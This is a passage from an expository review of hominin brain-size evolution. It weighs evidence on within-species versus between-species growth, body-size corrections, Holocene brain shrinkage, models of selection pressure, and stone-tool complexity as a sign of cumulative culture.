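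Replacement mattered most in three periods. Average brain size rose between 2.3 and 2.0 million years ago partly because *Homo* appeared, and over the next 300,000 years partly because small-brained hominins disappeared from southern Africa. After 1.4 million years ago, the disappearance of *Paranthropus*, a genus with massive jaws and small brains, from eastern Africa also helped raise the average. Growth within lineages was the main cause from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, from 1.1 to 0.8 million years ago, and again after 500,000 years ago.

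These dates refer to the first and last known skulls, and new finds will move them. But they make it hard to infer selection pressure directly from the trend. The constant-pressure premise is about differences between individuals within a population. *Paranthropus* was a side branch, so its disappearance raised the hominin average without affecting our ancestors' brains, which is why Gingerich left it out. The arrival of larger-brained species is harder to classify, since selection may have enlarged brains in small populations that left no fossils.

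Du's team also suspects that species with larger brains lasted longer. A species' average brain size and the length of its fossil record had a rank correlation of 0.41 (1 would be a perfect match). Larger brains may have protected species from extinction, but the correlation could also exist because larger-brained species had larger bodies or lived over wider areas.

### Separating the two kinds of growth

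Püschel and colleagues used a statistical model that separates changes in brain size within species from differences between species. They split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. Suppose one species has skulls from 2.0 and 1.8 million years ago, and another has skulls from 600,000 and 400,000 years ago. The model estimates whether the later species had larger brains than the earlier one and, separately, whether the later skull of each species had a larger brain than the earlier skull. It also accounts for body mass and how closely the species are related.

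Many of these inputs are uncertain, so the team created 1,000 versions of the data. In each version, they assigned every skull a random date within its possible range. Skulls that specialists classify differently could also change species between versions. The team paired the versions with 1,000 possible family trees and counted a result as significant only if it held in at least 95 percent of the runs. They repeated this for 24 variants of the analysis.

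Later skulls had larger brains than earlier skulls of the same species. Between species, time had no significant effect on brain size once the model allowed for body mass and ancestry, and any effect would have been small. The number of times a lineage had split did not help predict its brain size. Püschel and colleagues conclude that ordinary change within populations can explain the whole expansion, and that the classic punctuated account is wrong.

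The evidence for growth within species is stronger than the evidence that splitting into new species had no effect. Tattersall and colleagues list brain volumes for only 21 species, some of them provisional, and a test across so few could easily miss a real effect. The model also attributes much of the difference between species to shared ancestry. If a burst occurred at the origin of an early species, all its descendants would inherit the change, and the model might attribute some of it to ancestry instead of splitting.

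Tattersall and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that most increases in brain size, perhaps all of them, coincided with the arrival of new species. In Africa they find no consistent rise between about 2.0 million and 900,000 years ago. A skull of 1,067 ml from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania is at least 1.2 million years old, while one from Olorgesailie in Kenya, from about 900,000 years ago, held only 700 to 800 ml. *Homo heidelbergensis* then appeared around 600,000 years ago with an average of 1,227 ml.

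The fossils from Java show how much of this disagreement comes from the naming of species. The oldest group, from Sangiran, has an average brain volume of 917 ml. A group from Sambungmacan, probably about 500,000 years old, averages 986 ml, and the youngest, from Ngandong, averages 1,148 ml. If all of them are *Homo erectus*, brains grew by 231 ml within one species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, only 69 ml of that growth occurred within *Homo erectus*, and the other 162 ml came with a new species.

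Püschel's team tested other classifications, but the ones they name mostly merge species, and Tattersall and colleagues object that palaeoanthropologists already recognise too few. The dispute about species therefore remains open, but it matters less for the pace of growth, since renaming the skulls from Java would not shorten the interval between them.

Tattersall and colleagues also observe that brains grew separately in at least three lines: *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia, the Neanderthals and their forerunners in Europe, and the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* in Africa. This is more likely to have happened because selection favoured larger brains in several places, or because all three lines had inherited something that made further growth useful, than because of a single lucky mutation in one population. Most of the growth in Java also came after one million years ago, since a skull from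 about 800,000 years ago still held only 940 ml. The Javan fossils are therefore compatible with a slowdown in both regions at about the same time.

### Bodies and dates

Gingerich, Weber and Du's team did not correct for body size. This matters most for the increase in brain size after two million years ago, when bodies grew from about 40 kg to 60 kg or more.

If brain size usually rises with body mass to the power of 0.75, a 60 kg hominin would have a brain 36 percent larger than a 40 kg one without any increase in relative brain size. If the power is 0.5, the difference is only 22 percent. Average brain volume rose by 85 percent, from 446 to 825 ml. Correcting for this difference in body mass leaves a relative increase of 37 percent if the power is 0.75 and 51 percent if it is 0.5.

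Researchers have traditionally assumed that one fixed power relates brain size to body size across a whole group of animals. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) compared 4,679 species, from bees to whales, and found that this assumption is almost always wrong. As bodies become larger, each further increase adds less to the brain. They trace this curve to the relationship between brain and body size within species, which weakens as body mass rises. A correction for body size that uses one fixed power may therefore be too strong for large animals or too weak for small ones, and early studies of relative brain size in hominins may need to be rechecked.

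Du's team did not correct for body mass because estimating it from fossils adds error. Püschel and colleagues did, but 184 of their 285 skulls had no body mass estimate. They gave each of these a random value from the range known for its species. For species with at least 20 specimens, they also considered the skull's age and region. The same individual might therefore weigh 50 kg in one version of the data and 65 kg in another.

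Random values reflect how little is known, but they cannot preserve a link between an individual's brain size and body size. If later members of a species had bigger bodies, and bigger brains as a result, the whole increase could appear in the model as an effect of time. Püschel's team found no effect of body mass within species, which is partly what one would expect from random values. However, they point out that the link is also weak within living species of macaques, baboons and apes, and among people. The trend within species also remained when they filled the gaps differently. Body size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend.

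Dating errors are larger for older fossils, which makes recent brain growth seem more burst-like than early growth. According to Gingerich, the standard error is usually 5 to 8 percent of a fossil's age, so it is 150,000 to 240,000 years for a skull from three million years ago but only 5,000 to 8,000 years for one from 100,000 years ago. A rapid change three million years ago would therefore look smooth, while the same change in Neanderthals could look sharp. Dating errors do not explain why early brains hardly grew, because the early skulls are similar in size and mixing up their dates would not hide a rise.

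### Does uneven growth rule out constant pressure?

Du and colleagues tested whether uniform selection could have produced the growth they found within lineages. They used this formula:

**growth factor = (1 + evolvability × strength of selection) ^ number of generations**

Evolvability is the proportional change in a trait per generation for one unit of selection. The calculation uses a selection strength of 0.28, the median from a survey of field studies that allowed for selection on related traits. At that strength, an individual with a brain 10 percent larger than average has about 2.8 percent more surviving offspring. With an evolvability of 0.006 percent, brains should grow by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years, or about 11,000 generations.

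The observed growth within lineages was slower in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. To match the average, the team had to halve the strength of selection to 0.14, which is too weak for most field studies to distinguish from zero. They inferred that selection must have fluctuated, with episodes of growth between periods of stasis or drift too short to show up in the fossils.

Their figure for evolvability is very low, though. The previous section's values, a heritability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 percent, give an evolvability of 0.5 percent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005), about 80 times higher. With that value, selection at the usual strength would multiply brain volume by a factor of more than five million in 300,000 years, and matching the fossils would require less than 1 percent of that strength.

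Constant selection of ordinary strength is therefore even less plausible than Du's team suggests. That leaves the two possibilities from the previous section, that selection was extremely weak throughout or that it fluctuated. Du's team prefers fluctuation because selection that weak would be unusual among living populations, but the fossil trend fits both.

Püschel and colleagues object to constant pressure for a different reason. They found that brains grew slowly within early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster within *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. The correlation between how recent a species was and how fast its brain grew was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. If one weak pressure had acted on all hominins throughout, the team would expect roughly the same trend within each species. They measured growth as a proportion of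 brain size, so the acceleration doesn't come from larger brains gaining more millilitres.

This acceleration is good evidence against Lee and Wolpoff's view that neither the pressure nor the response changed much. It is weaker evidence that the pressure itself increased, since brains could have responded more strongly to the same pressure. Püschel's team thinks the acceleration is consistent with feedback between brains and social life, culture, technology or language, which could increase both the pressure and the response.

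The contrast may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the later species mostly have shorter fossil records and rates of evolution tend to be higher over shorter intervals. Skulls usually classed as Neanderthal cover about 135,000 years, for example, while *Australopithecus afarensis* lasted some 900,000. But noise of this kind should produce steep declines as well as steep increases, so it doesn't explain why brains consistently grew in later species.

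### The hominins that kept small brains

Not every hominin species followed the trend. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago, and the two braincases listed by Tattersall and colleagues held 465 and 560 ml. Gingerich's trend line gives about 1,250 ml for that date, so *naledi* was about nine standard deviations below it. *Homo floresiensis*, from Flores, was even further below the trend for its time.

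Nobody knows the ancestry of either species well. Weber attributes the small size of *floresiensis* to dwarfism, which is common in large animals that become isolated on islands. If so, its ancestors had larger brains. Tattersall and colleagues think it more likely that both species kept the low ratio of brain to body size of much earlier hominins, and would remove both from the genus *Homo*. On their account, brains in these two lines stayed close to the size of an *Australopithecus* brain while brains in other lines tripled in size.

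Gingerich plotted the two species but did not analyse them, because he was studying the line that led to living people. Weber left them out as side branches, then repeated his calculations with them and found almost no difference. Püschel's team also got the same results when they tested whether these species followed a different pattern from the rest. This is unsurprising, because the two species account for only a few of the hundreds of skulls behind the trend.

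Researchers who select only fossils on the way to large-brained humans will find that brains grew, just as someone who studies only surviving companies will find that companies grow. Choosing fossils this way is legitimate for a claim about our own ancestors, but not for a claim that natural selection steadily favored larger brains in hominins generally. At least one population, and possibly two, survived for a very long time without any visible effect of such pressure. Either larger brains gave their members little advantage, or the extra energy a larger brain needs cancelled out the advantage. In both cases, the net pressure on brain size depended on where and how a population lived.

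### Have brains shrunk?

If human brains really have shrunk since the Ice Age, the decline would be the most abrupt change in the record. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues fitted a line with several bends to brain sizes from 987 skulls covering 9.8 million years, and dated the decline to between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago. They used the same method to date earlier changes in the rate of brain evolution to about 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, close to two of Gingerich's turning points.

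Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, rejected the finding that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. The Holocene is the period since the last Ice Age, roughly the past 11,700 years. More than half of the skulls in the sample came from the last 100 years, according to *No, human brain did not shrink 3000 years ago*, a summary from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Only 23 came from the time when brains had supposedly shrunk, and they included skulls from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. Societies in these places took up farming and became more complex at different times, so the sample could hardly show that social complexity caused brains to shrink.

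The critics then averaged the skulls within 100-year periods so that the huge modern sample would not dominate, and the decline disappeared. They could not find a reduction over any period since the origin of our species, according to Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*.

DeSilva, Fannin, Cheney and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, agreed that the modern skulls could have made their date for the decline too recent, and they added more skulls from the thinly covered period. But they objected to the 100-year averages, because one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century counts as much as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They also cited 19 studies since 1934 that had reported a decline, by 8.5 percent on average.

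In their revised data, 136 Ice Age skulls of *Homo sapiens* average 1,458 ml and recent people average 1,304 ml, a decline of 154 ml. The modern figure is disputed. A worldwide collection of 5,288 skulls gives 1,349 ml, which reduces the decline to 109 ml, and other samples go as high as 1,392 ml, which reduces it to 66 ml. All three comparisons show smaller brains today, but they depend on whether 136 surviving skulls fairly represent people who lived over almost 300,000 years.

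A decline in brain size seems more likely than not, but its date is very uncertain. DeSilva and colleagues show that skulls from before 3,000 years ago are significantly larger than later ones. The same difference would appear if brains had shrunk 8,000 years ago, since most of the earlier skulls would still be large and most of the later ones small. They think brains probably shrank at different rates in different regions.

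The pace of the shrinkage depends heavily on its date. If brains lost one standard deviation over 10,000 years, they changed by 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, about 24 times the long-run rate of growth. If they lost it over 2,000 years, the rate was about 120 times the long-run rate. Some of the difference from the long-run rate arises because the interval is short. Selection can produce either rate, and poorer nutrition could have reduced brain size without any genetic change.

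DeSilva's team suggests that people needed less brain tissue once they lived in large groups and could rely on the knowledge of specialists. They compare this with ants, because workers in some species with complex societies have evolved smaller brains. Tattersall and colleagues instead attribute the shrinkage to symbolic thought, which they believe did more with less tissue and began around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. If brains began to shrink only in the last 10,000 years, as DeSilva and colleagues maintain, this explanation works only if the effect was delayed by some 90,000 years.

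Neither proposal is well tested. A simpler explanation for at least part of the change is that human bodies also became smaller during the Holocene, and smaller bodies usually have smaller brains.

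## What selected for larger brains, and did the cause change?

No proposed cause explains the timing of hominin brain growth on its own, and the cause probably changed. Finding food in difficult places could have favoured larger brains from the beginning of *Homo*. Accumulated culture could have favoured them only once it existed, which may not have been until the last 700,000 years or so. The evidence for this change is limited, and steady social competition may have contributed throughout.

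Natural selection favors a larger brain only when its benefits outweigh its disadvantages, which are large in humans. The modern human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, and large-headed babies are difficult to deliver. Human bodies also grow slowly while the brain develops, which keeps children small and vulnerable for longer (McElreath 2018, *Sizing up human brain evolution*). Most explanations of what outweighed these disadvantages fall into four groups, and each implies a different pattern of selection over time.

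| Proposed cause | How it would enlarge brains | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology and climate | Clever individuals find more food in harsh or changeable places | Pulses that follow the environment |
| Social competition | Clever individuals outwit their rivals, whose descendants become cleverer in turn | A sustained push |
| Culture | Larger brains hold more learned skills, and a larger stock of skills makes learning more valuable | Acceleration |
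| Relaxed limits | Better food or easier childcare makes a larger brain affordable | Growth after each improvement, then a halt |

Researchers have mostly tested these explanations by looking for correlations with brain size, and the results conflict. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* calls the evidence for ecological causes relatively weak, because braincase volume is less closely associated with climate and parasites than with population density. But DeCasien and colleagues (2017) found that diet predicts brain size in primates and sociality does not, while Grabowski and colleagues (2023) found that both matter. Even a consistent correlation would not show which caused which. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out that large groups may have favoured large brains, but brains that grew for some other reason may also have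 made large groups possible.

### An energy budget for the brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get around this problem with a mathematical model. It follows a female hominin's energy through her life and calculates what size of brain would evolve under different conditions:

1. Her body size and her skill at getting food determine how much energy she has.
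2. At each age, her genes divide the energy available for growth between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body.
3. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills.
4. Those skills bring in more food.
5. The amount of reproductive tissue she grows determines how many offspring she has.

In this model, a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary tissue. A 1.3 kg brain therefore needs about 270 kilocalories a day, while an *Australopithecus*-sized brain needs about 90. The larger brain evolves only if the benefit of the extra skills it holds outweighs the need for extra food.

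A female can face four kinds of challenge in getting food. She can forage alone, forage with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix that best reproduced each species' adult brain and body size. For *Homo sapiens*, the best mix was 60 percent foraging alone, 30 percent cooperation and 10 percent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals, it was 80 percent foraging alone and 20 percent cooperation.

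The figures of 60 percent for ecology and 30 percent for cooperation describe how often an individual meets each kind of challenge, not how much of brain growth each caused. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because individuals can rely on a partner's skills and save the energy. Neanderthals evolve the larger brains because they solve more problems alone. Competition between individuals can start an arms race, but the resulting brains need too much energy for a human-sized brain to be a stable outcome. In *How human brains became so big* (2018), González-Forero summed up the result as "social demands fail to lead to human sized brains".

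Difficult foraging favors larger brains only if individuals keep benefiting as they learn more skills. If the hundredth skill adds almost nothing to the food supply, a brain that can hold a hundred skills wastes energy. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolve only when the benefit of each new skill declines slowly. They suggest that culture might have this effect, since a good learner in a group that has accumulated a lot of knowledge always has something else worth learning. But the model does not include culture, so this is an interpretation of one of its settings.

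On these results, the causes of brain growth changed. The model fits earlier species best if they got most of their food cooperatively, and later species best if they got most of it alone. The switch to slowly declining benefits comes after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, which agrees with studies of stone tools that date cumulative culture to the Middle Pleistocene. The claim about early cooperation looks more doubtful. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that cooperative feeding varies widely among chimpanzees, whose males hunt together more often at Taï, in Ivory Coast, than at Gombe, in Tanzania.

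The model could also match the fossils for the wrong reasons, because it has so many adjustable numbers. The researchers used three of them, which set the mix of challenges, to match just two values, adult brain size and adult body size. They set another seven at least partly by adjusting them until the simulated females grew up at roughly the right pace.

It also leaves out most of what people usually mean by social competition. Rivals in the model compete only for food, and every individual has the same chance of surviving from one year to the next. Cleverness cannot help anyone win a mate or avoid being killed by a predator or a neighbour. There is some evidence that brains matter for survival in other animals. Kotrschal and colleagues reported in 2015 that brain size affected the survival of female guppies, though not males, under threat from predators. The model is evidence against competition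 for food as the main cause, but we can learn little from it about other kinds of competition.

### Growth without direct selection

The original model calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also calculated the path and found that brains could evolve to human size without direct selection on brain size or skill.

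Direct selection on a trait is the effect the trait has on offspring when every other trait stays the same. In the model, a female's fertility depends only on her mature ovarian follicles, the small sacs that release eggs. If two females have the same number of follicles at every age, they will have the same expected number of offspring, even if one has a much larger brain. Brains grow because mutations that enlarge them also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life:

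**change in brain size = sum over all ages of (genetic covariance of brain size with follicle count × selection on follicle count)**, multiplied by the supply of mutations

Genetic covariance measures how far the same mutations change brain size and follicle count together. If selection on follicle count stays at 0.1 while the covariance rises from 0.01 to 0.04, brain size evolves four times as fast. González-Forero found that hard foraging and slowly declining benefits of learning affect the covariance, presumably because a child who grows a larger brain gets more food as an adult and can turn that food into follicles.

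The result challenges ordinary ideas about selection for intelligence less than it first appears to, because González-Forero assumed that survival was constant and that fertility depended on follicles alone, which ruled out direct selection on brains from the start. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles themselves call the finding perhaps trivial in hindsight. An earlier analysis assumed that selection on other traits did not matter and concluded the opposite, that selection on brain size must have driven the growth. Neither study can show which assumption is right. Some genetic evidence links brains and fertility, including a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and those active in the testis, but it doesn't show that this link caused brains to grow.

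In the model, skilled females eat better and so have more offspring. That counts as selection pressure on cognition, whether or not the effect passes through follicles. González-Forero calls the sum of direct and indirect effects total selection. In his simulation, it favoured larger brains at first and slightly smaller ones by the end. Total selection for skill stayed positive but weakened as the simulated brain more than doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg.

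In the simulation, the outcome also depended on the ancestors' body size. Under the conditions that led to human-sized brains, lineages that started with small bodies lost their brains almost entirely, while those that started with larger bodies evolved large brains. The same environment could therefore have had opposite effects on two hominin populations.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulated growth with the fossils, and the timing matches poorly for several species. If each simulated step represents the 11,500 years that a mutation might take to spread, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals reach their full brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *habilis*-like ancestor. In the fossil record, brains as large as those typical of *heidelbergensis* appear only about 600,000 years ago, some two million years after *Homo* began. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*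 swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, probably because the researchers changed the conditions all at once. The researchers have not calibrated the simulation's speed, so even a good match in timing would have meant little. González-Forero says that his model shows why human brain size could have evolved but has not established why it did.

### When brains and culture reinforce each other

Culture could have increased the pressure on cognition without any change in climate, diet or rivals. If larger brains let a population preserve more knowledge, children gain more from being good learners, and selection for learning becomes stronger. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled brains as stores of information that individuals work out for themselves or learn from others. They found that this process can become self-sustaining, but only under a narrow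 range of conditions. Markov and Markov simulated a similar runaway process in 2020, and Püschel and colleagues cite their work among the explanations that fit faster increases in brain size in later species.

Small improvements in copying can have a large effect on how long knowledge lasts. Suppose one person invents a skill, a single pupil tries to learn it, that pupil later teaches one other person, and so on. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

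**expected number of people in the chain = 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)**

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on whether human evolution tells us anything about the pace of AI progress, argues that the value of culture may rise abruptly as a species becomes better at copying. In its example, raising the reliability of copying from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average length of a chain of people copying from one another, from 10 to 20. An improvement from 50 to 55 percent would lengthen the chain by only 11 percent.

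A long chain does not by itself give anyone more children. But suppose the population invents one new skill per generation. It will have about 10 skills in circulation if copying is 90 percent reliable, and about 20 if it is 95 percent reliable. Someone whose reliability is one percentage point above average will learn an extra 0.1 skills in the first case and an extra 0.2 in the second. If every skill is equally useful, the same difference in ability brings twice the benefit in the second case, so selection on copying is twice as strong.

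This can produce a sharp acceleration. Suppose reliability starts at 50 percent and improves each generation in proportion to the number of skills in circulation, at a pace that would take it to 100 percent in a million years.

| Reliability of copying | Skills in circulation | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 750,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 960,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 990,000 |

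The number of skills takes 750,000 years to double for the first time, and only 30,000 years to go from 10 to 20. Returns on selection are constant here by assumption, so all the acceleration comes from rising pressure. The speed of the last stages is unrealistic, because real copying would reach limits long before it became perfect, and better copying might need more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy.

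Where the curve is steep also depends on how many people learn from each person. If everyone who knows a skill tries to teach two others, a new skill will eventually die out when reliability is 50 percent or less. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 33 percent at 55 percent reliability and about 99 percent at 90 percent reliability, so going from 90 to 95 percent makes very little difference. The threshold is still sharp, but it comes at a much lower reliability.

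In Lewis and Laland's model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), reliable copying mattered more to the growth of culture than combining or modifying existing traits, and entirely new inventions seemed unimportant. But a species first has to evolve reliable copying. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that it evolves when learning on one's own is costly and infrequent, and that it is more robust when skills are simple and problems easy. These conditions may be rare enough to explain why many animals learn from each other but hardly any accumulate culture. They also seem to conflict with González-Forero's finding that brains grow when foraging is hard, although the two models define difficulty differently.

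### Cheaper brains

Richer food, cooking, or help with raising children could have let our ancestors support larger brains even if the benefit of intelligence never changed. Brains would then have grown after each improvement until the burden of supporting more tissue again matched the benefit.

The weakness of this explanation is that spare energy doesn't have to go into larger brains. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* makes this objection to the idea that brains grew because helpers took over some of the work of raising children. A mother with energy to spare could have more or larger babies, or live longer. If her offspring grew larger brains instead, larger brains must have been more advantageous than the alternatives, and the explanation is incomplete without a reason for that advantage.

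The timing is also a problem for dietary explanations. Some australopiths were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago. Tattersall and colleagues say that this should have greatly improved their diet, yet their brains did not grow as a result. Control of fire seems to have begun or become established in the Middle Pleistocene. Cooking could therefore have helped supply the energy for brain growth over the last 700,000 years, but it could explain the growth that began around two million years ago only if hominins were cooking much earlier than that.

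Food limits brain size in all of the explanations. The idea that brains became easier to fuel is most convincing as a condition that allowed some other cause to enlarge them.

### Do the dates favour any cause?

Gingerich finds no simple explanation in the records of the environment, other animals or hominin behaviour for his turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago. Those records also do not explain why growth and stasis alternated. This is a general judgement, and he does not report a statistical test of it.

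It would be difficult to test convincingly whether climate caused the changes in brain growth, because the dates of the turning points are so uncertain. The second could have happened anywhere from 1.6 to 1.2 million years ago, and the ranges for all three together cover 1.7 million of the 3.2 million years in the record. A climatic event at a random date would have about a 53 percent chance of falling within one of these ranges, so a match is weak evidence that the event affected brain growth. The effects of shorter climate cycles are even harder to test. Ice ages have come roughly every 100,000 years for most of the last 800,000 years, and the error in dating a typical fossil is about as long as that interval.

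Researchers can instead compare fossils with the estimated climate where and when each individual lived. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) did this for the last million years in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*. They found that temperature was a major predictor of body size, while other variables predicted brain size. Cold climates could have produced larger bodies without affecting brains in the same way, so a correlation between climate and absolute brain size may be misleading.

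Climate in any one region is unlikely to have been the main cause of larger brains, because brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and eastern Asia. Tattersall and colleagues infer that the cause must have acted across the whole range of hominin environments. They also argue that growth was too irregular for social interaction to have driven it. This argument is weaker, since a steady social advantage could still produce uneven growth.

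A bigger problem for social competition is that many monkeys and apes also live in competitive groups, yet none has a brain close to human size. If competition made hominin brains larger, something else must have allowed the process to go so much further in *Homo*. The same objection applies to difficult foraging, and it is one reason González-Forero thinks ecology could produce a human-sized brain only in combination with culture.

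Feedback between brains and culture fits the faster brain growth within later species better than the other causes do. It does not fit the slowdown between about 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, unless some limit slowed the process and was later overcome. And if cumulative culture began only in the Middle Pleistocene, it cannot have caused the earlier brain growth, when bodies were also getting larger and the first *Homo* populations were spreading into new habitats.

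Two successive causes would explain both periods, but such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. The fossils also cannot yet rule out a single social or ecological cause whose effects depended on food, body size or the supply of useful mutations. They are clearer evidence against a single steady pressure that produced a steady response, and against spare energy as a complete explanation. Püschel and colleagues suggest adding climate and other environmental variables to their analysis of growth within species, which would test whether brains grew faster when conditions changed or kept accelerating regardless.

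## Do tools and art show sudden jumps in human thinking?

Stone tools became more complicated over the last million years, probably faster than before, but nobody can date the speed-up precisely. The evidence is much weaker for the best-known burst, a "human revolution" about 50,000 years ago in which people supposedly began to think as we do. The behaviours it was meant to explain appeared one at a time in Africa, some of them hundreds of thousands of years earlier. Technology can also advance suddenly or collapse while people's abilities stay the same, so a burst in the tools would be weak evidence of a burst in intelligence.

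### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Feedback between brains and culture can explain brain growth only after culture became cumulative, meaning that people passed on and improved knowledge until no individual could have invented it alone. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) studied how hominins made stone tools to find out when culture became cumulative.

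They treated each method of toolmaking as a recipe and counted its steps, which archaeologists call procedural units. Resting a stone on an anvil is one step, and hitting it with a hard hammer is another. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* had proposed this count because archaeologists often judged complexity by intuition, which made circular arguments easy. The sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. A 2.6-million-year-old sharp flake from Ethiopia took three steps. Blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

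The team also needed to know how complicated a tool can get without cumulative culture, and they used three baselines:

- **Other primates.** Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, fish for termites with a brush-tipped stick that takes up to six steps to make and maintain.
- **Beginners.** In some experiments, people with no experience tried to make stone tools.
- **Random flaking.** In another experiment, the knapper struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, with no finished tool in mind. Some of the results looked like hand axes, and the longest sequence had five steps.

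Together the baselines run from one to six steps.

| Period | Steps in the hominin tools | Compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | Within them |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping, slightly higher at the top |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Up to three times as high |

The figures for the two later periods come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault found that tools became significantly more complex than the baselines only after about 600,000 years ago, and they conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest cumulative culture in the Middle Pleistocene, because people then began to fix stone points to wooden shafts, which is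 very hard to learn just by watching.

The date depends on the threshold, though. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, analysed an earlier version of the data with 56 sequences and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. Much of the difference seems to come from the test. In the earlier work, Paige asked when the longest sequences first passed the baselines, and tools from Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, took seven steps to make, one more than a chimpanzee's termite probe. If one extra step is enough, culture could have contributed to the first period of brain growth, around two million years ago, as well as to the later one.

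Paige also tried to date when complexity began to rise faster. His best estimate was between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago (a 90 percent range), which covers most of the history of our species and a good deal before it. When he allowed for errors in the dates and the counting, a second possible date appeared near 2.7 million years ago. When he also thinned out the later sites to make them as scarce as the early ones, the range covered almost the entire record.

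Sites matter so much because only 12 of his 56 sequences are older than about 770,000 years. Even if complexity had never changed, the longest sequence would have had a 79 percent chance of being among the 44 later ones. But the median also rose, from five steps before about 800,000 years ago to ten between then and the end of the Ice Age, and a larger sample does not by itself raise a median. So tools did become more complicated, but it isn't clear that there was a sharp turning point.

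A second measure shows even less sign of a sudden jump. Paige counted the kinds of tools and cores (the stones from which knappers strike flakes) in each of 1,195 collections. The median was three in the early period, five in the later Ice Age and eight after it. He could not rule out that this number rose at a steady rate over the whole 3.3 million years.

Counting steps is also only one way to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* considers how the steps depend on one another. On this view, striking a late Acheulean flake is more complex than striking an early one because the knapper has to prepare the striking surface first, which raises the number of nested levels from four to six. Paige cites a similar ranking by Muller and colleagues (2017), which put the Levallois technique, in which the knapper shapes a core to produce a flake of a planned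 form, above the blade techniques that came later. Levallois is older than our species, so by this measure the most complex toolmaking did not originate with *Homo sapiens*.

### A longer record with fewer gaps

Textbooks used to describe the Oldowan, the first widespread stone technology, as monotonous for more than a million years. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* still takes roughly that view, and adds that orangutans can make similar tools if given the right stones. *The Unknown Oldowan* reports more skill and variety, including standardised small obsidian tools from Ethiopia, about 1.7 million years old.

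Archaeologists have also wondered whether hominins repeatedly forgot how to make tools and had to reinvent them. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the four longest gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa, which last about 90,000 to 180,000 years. They tested whether each gap was surprisingly long, given the spacing of the sites before or after it. None was, although one came fairly close (p = 0.07). The team infers that hominins in Africa made stone tools continuously from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago and that any effect of toolmaking on the evolution of their minds "could have been ever present".

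This is the closest archaeology comes to supporting constant pressure, but it still falls short. A habit can last two million years while its value rises and falls, as Key and colleagues expect. Each comparison used only five or ten neighbouring sites, so the test could have detected only a very long interruption. Hominins might have lost the craft for a few thousand years without leaving a visible gap.

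Early humans might also have reinvented stone toolmaking many times. Popular Archaeology's *Stone tool-making practiced by early humans may not have required cultural transmission* describes an experiment in which 25 people who knew nothing about toolmaking all worked out the early techniques alone. But in an experiment by Morgan and colleagues (2015), which Paige describes, people learned to make sharp flakes more efficiently when someone could show or tell them how. Selection could therefore have favoured good learners even when the craft was simple enough to reinvent.

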